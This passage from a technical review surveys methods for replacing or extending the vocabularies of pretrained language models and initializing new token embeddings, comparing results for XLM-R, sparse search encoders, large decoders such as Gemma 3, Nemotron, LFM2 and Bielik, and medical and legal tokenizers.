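To explain this, Downey and colleagues plotted XLM-R's embedding table in two dimensions. Latin tokens, Cyrillic tokens and common symbols lay in separate regions, and within each script, tokens that begin a word were separate from those that continue one. They argue that the body has adapted to each script having its own region, while random vectors are scattered around the origin regardless of script.

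The vectors matched to script support this account. They encode only a token's region, not its meaning, yet with an updated body they raised part-of-speech tagging accuracy from 72.4% to 86.9%. But they also corrected the scale of the starting vectors. Downey and colleagues drew their random vectors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same large scale that handicapped Stern and colleagues' next-token model. Testing random vectors with the mean and spread of XLM-R's whole embedding table, regardless of script, would have separated the two explanations.

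By contrast, Artetxe and colleagues froze an English body, trained new embeddings from scratch, and came within a few points of jointly trained models. An English body has been trained mostly on one script, so new vectors may have to reach only one region of the embedding space. XLM-R had also already been trained on most of the eight languages, so replacing its embedding table discarded knowledge of them, while an English BERT had little such knowledge to lose, and Artetxe and colleagues trained for longer. A shortage of text is not the main reason for XLM-R's poor results, since even Russian part-of-speech accuracy fell from 98.6% to 80.2% with random embeddings and a frozen body. Nobody seems to have run the same procedure on an English and a multilingual body of the same design.

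Replacing the vocabulary helped most in languages where XLM-R was weakest, provided the new embeddings were initialized well. FOCUS, one such initialization method, raised part-of-speech tagging accuracy in North Sami from 71.2% to 92.1%. The unmodified model remained slightly better for Estonian, Hebrew and Russian.

### Finding the right old tokens

*SemBridge* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested starting values in sparse encoders, which are search-engine models that represent each query or document by weights on the tokens in their vocabulary. One of the four English encoders adapted in the paper had only two Korean tokens, so it had almost nothing to represent a Korean query with.

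SemBridge copies the vectors of shared tokens. It then passes every old token and every remaining new one through a multilingual model that gives words of similar meaning similar vectors. For each of these new tokens, it uses a stricter variant of sparsemax to select a few old tokens, then averages their vectors. For the Korean word for "home", it averaged the vectors of "house", "casa" and "homes", while FOCUS, which can use only shared tokens, averaged those of 28 Chinese characters.

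The next table shows results for one encoder, SPLADE-v3, averaged over Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean and Russian. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right answers appear near the top of the search results.

| Vocabulary and start | Before training | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Old vocabulary | 0.009 | 0.564 |
| New, random | 0.014 | 0.395 |
| New, random with the old table's statistics | 0.334 | 0.644 |
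| New, FOCUS | 0.176 | 0.624 |
| New, SemBridge | 0.422 | 0.697 |

SemBridge did best, and its advantage lasted through fine-tuning. The method in the third row copies the vectors of shared tokens, as all the methods do, and draws the rest at random with the mean and spread of the old table. These random vectors carry no information about particular words, yet after fine-tuning the method did better than FOCUS and far better than ordinary random vectors. Much of the apparent benefit of finding related words may therefore come from matching the mean and spread of the vectors the body was trained with. The high score before training probably reflects the task, since a search engine can often find an answer by matching identical words, which only requires their vectors to be distinct.

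### Large next-token models

Four recent projects changed the vocabularies of much larger decoders. Smith and colleagues extended LFM2 for Hindi, Vietnamese, Thai and other languages and released the weights as LFM2.5. Ociepa and colleagues replaced Bielik's tokeniser, and Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl extended Google's Gemma 3 for Ukrainian. Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) added Hindi tokens to the company's Nemotron model in *Beyond Initialization Loss*. The scores in the table come from different tests, so they can be compared only within a row.

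| Model and test language | Tokens added or replaced | Body frozen (tokens of text) | Whole model (tokens of text) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Ukrainian | over 80,000 | 0.24 billion | none | 78.2 | 77.3 |
| Nemotron 30B, Hindi | 25,600 | none | about 50 billion | 63.6 | 63.8 |
| Bielik 11B, Polish | 32,000 | 4 billion | 16 billion | 65.9 | 64.1 |
| LFM2 8B, Hindi | 61,866 | 600 billion | 400 billion | 32.0 | 39.6 |

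In three of the four cases, the model was about as good at the target language as before but needed fewer tokens for it. Nemotron, for example, needed 36% fewer tokens for Hindi. Only LFM2 became much more accurate, and it had by far the most training. Smith and colleagues did not train the version with the old vocabulary on the same 400 billion tokens, so the gain may come more from the extra text than from the new vocabulary.

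**Informed and uninformed starts.** Joshi and colleagues compared more than 20 starting methods. Their uninformed baseline was the mean of all the old vectors plus very slight noise, so the new Hindi tokens started with almost identical vectors. After 50 steps, or about 0.42 billion tokens, the loss was 5.53 for this baseline, 3.28 for a version of FOCUS, and 2.81 for averaging the old vectors of each new token's pieces. Averaging has an advantage because the body has already learned to process those pieces as a word. The comparison is a little unfair to FOCUS, since Joshi and colleagues used public Hindi word vectors instead of training new ones on text split by the new tokeniser.

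The best method treated the input and output tables differently and reached 2.72. Vectors that point in different directions partly cancel when averaged, so the averages are too short. Joshi and colleagues scaled up the input vectors to match the length of existing Hindi token vectors. When they did the same to the output vectors, the loss before training rose from 7.4 to 17.6. For the output table, they instead used unscaled averages that gave longer pieces more weight. A model with tied embeddings can't combine the two approaches because its input and output share one table.

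Informed initialization of the new embeddings mostly saves training time. On a Hindi knowledge test, the best method scored 57.0% and the baseline 32.0% after 500 steps, but the gap had narrowed to 62.8% against 56.4% after 3,500. It is also hard to pick a method without doing any training. One variant had almost the lowest loss before training, but after 50 steps it was among the worst of the methods that average the embeddings of a token's pieces.

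Replacing Gemma's vocabulary, before any further training, lowered its average on two Ukrainian multiple-choice tests from 78.2% to 54.0% with trans-tokenisation, 43.0% with FOCUS and 23.6% with WECHSEL, which is about chance. The model also lost nearly all its ability to write Ukrainian or translate it, as its average score on these tasks fell from 12.7 to 2.1 with FOCUS and 0.1 with trans-tokenisation.

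Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl then trained the new embeddings for seven hours with the body frozen. Ordinary next-token training from the FOCUS start raised the two averages to 73.8 and 8.7, and three and a half more hours brought no clear improvement. Their own method reached 77.3 and 11.8 in the same seven hours. It runs the old and new versions on the same text and splits the text wherever both tokenisers have a token boundary. It then adjusts the new vectors so that each stretch affects the attention output as it did in the old version. Because the new version is trained to match the old one, the method can recover the old model's knowledge of Ukrainian but can't add to it. It also worked less well on smaller models. In tests with Gemma 3 4B on four other languages, the average for writing and translation was 6.1, against 10.8 for the original model.

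When Smith and colleagues swapped LFM2's vocabulary, its accuracy on a Vietnamese knowledge test fell from 35.8% to 25.6%. Accuracy rose to 38.8% after they trained the new vectors alone, and to 47.4% after they went on to train the whole model. The last stage used additional text, so Downey and colleagues provide better evidence that updating the body helps, because they trained both versions for the same number of steps. Many developers still freeze the body at first to protect it from poor vectors. *TokAlign* (2025) reports that training the embeddings and output head first prevents a spike in the loss.

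**Old vectors under a frozen body.** While the body of LFM2 was frozen, Smith and colleagues normally trained only the new rows of its tied embedding tables. When they also trained the copied rows, the score on a programming test fell from 43.9 to 1.8, and the model began to repeat itself. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, stayed at 61.3. They suspect that the copied vectors had matched the frozen body well and drifted away from it during training. Evaluating these methods only with multiple-choice tests can therefore miss such damage, since a model can still recognise right answers after it has lost the ability to write them.

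Replacing a model's tokeniser to suit one language can make the model worse at others. Bielik's new tokeniser lowered its average on a reading test in 28 European languages from 83.0% to 77.4%, while its Polish score fell by only about one point. *Bielik 11B v3* (2026), the report on the original model, gives support for over 30 languages as a reason for keeping Mistral's tokeniser. Extending a vocabulary is safer for other languages because the old tokens remain. Nemotron scored 74.8% on the English version of the knowledge test before its Hindi extension and 74.4% after.

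### Medical and legal vocabularies

A specialist domain usually gains less from a new vocabulary than a language the old vocabulary covers poorly. *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025) reports that a tokeniser built for law and finance needs 0.318 tokens per character for the United States Code, 14% fewer than the 0.372 GPT-4o's tokeniser needs. LFM2's new vocabulary cut the number of tokens in Hindi and Thai text by 58% and 75%. Most words in a court opinion are ordinary English, for which the old tokens and vectors already work.

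In *Learning Faster with Better Tokens*, Balde, Roy and colleagues (2026) compared adding domain tokens with keeping the general vocabulary in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's tokeniser splits "Osteoporosis" into O, ste, opor and osis. They gave each model 10,000 medical or legal tokens, initialised each new token's embedding as the average of its pieces' embeddings, and trained the model on 100 million tokens of domain text. They also continued pretraining other copies on domain text with the original vocabulary. To limit the vocabulary's growth, they first used the new tokens to replace under-trained or unreachable ones, which they identified with Land and Bartolo's method. Llama had 1,528 such tokens and Qwen had 3,987.

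The adapted models scored about 3% higher than the baselines at summarising randomly chosen medical and legal documents, and a little over 4% higher on documents with many badly split words. They also reached their best checkpoint 35 to 55% sooner than models with the old vocabulary. The training updated the body only through small added matrices, so updating every weight might narrow the gap.

Warr and colleagues found larger differences in small models without a pretrained body. They trained one model per vocabulary to summarise radiology reports and measured how much its wording overlapped with the radiologists' summaries. For CT scans, the vocabulary built from radiology reports scored 0.423 and GPT-2's scored 0.395. After pretraining on medical abstracts, the gap shrank from 0.028 to 0.017, and GPT-2's vocabulary scored slightly higher on a test of whether the summary named the right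 diseases. Pretraining apparently teaches a model to combine the pieces of split words. For chest X-rays, however, the specialised vocabulary kept its large lead (0.359 against 0.220), so pretraining doesn't always make up for a poor tokeniser.

### When the old embeddings are an asset

Developers have most directly tested copying the vectors of tokens that the old and new vocabularies share. In Downey and colleagues' single-language runs, this beat starting every vector at random in all 30 comparisons that held the language, task and treatment of the body fixed. The size of the random vectors may have exaggerated the difference, but Chi and colleagues also found that an English body was useful for other languages only when it kept some of its old vectors.

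The evidence on related scripts is weaker. Downey and colleagues matched vectors to a script's region, but they did not write one language in two scripts to see which helped more. Results from an older translation system suggest that related grammar could account for some of the apparent effect. Mullov, Pham and Waibel (2021), in *Unsupervised Transfer Learning in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation with Cross-Lingual Word Embeddings*, trained the system on English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, using fixed word vectors aligned across languages. They then gave it aligned vectors for languages it had never seen and translated from those languages. It scored 36.4 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from Portuguese into English and 12.8 from Russian. Every word in the system carried a language label and had its own vector, so Portuguese's advantage cannot come from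 shared tokens or letters, but it could come from similar grammar or better-aligned word vectors.

Old embeddings should also help when there is little target text, but the direct evidence comes mostly from one language. Downey and colleagues continued training XLM-R with its full old vocabulary on Erzya, Hebrew and Telugu. In Erzya, a Uralic language with very little text, the old vocabulary scored 85.1% on part-of-speech tagging, while the best replacement scored 79.0%. For Hebrew the difference was only 0.3 points. XLM-R had never been trained on Erzya, so the old vocabulary may have helped because the model had learned Cyrillic tokens from other languages. Keeping the full vocabulary took two to three times as much computation. Chen and colleagues varied the amount of text, but only for new embeddings. A proper test would compare the old vocabulary with a new one on different amounts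 of text in the same language.

When there is plenty of target text and the tokeniser fits it badly, the old vocabulary is a disadvantage, as the token counts for Thai and Polish show. Developers can still keep the existing vectors while adding better tokens, as Smith and colleagues did. None of these adaptations showed that a finished model's old vectors were a worse start than fresh ones for the same tokens. The evidence for such harm comes from the single-source models, and it is hard to interpret because of a lower learning rate and two suspicious runs.
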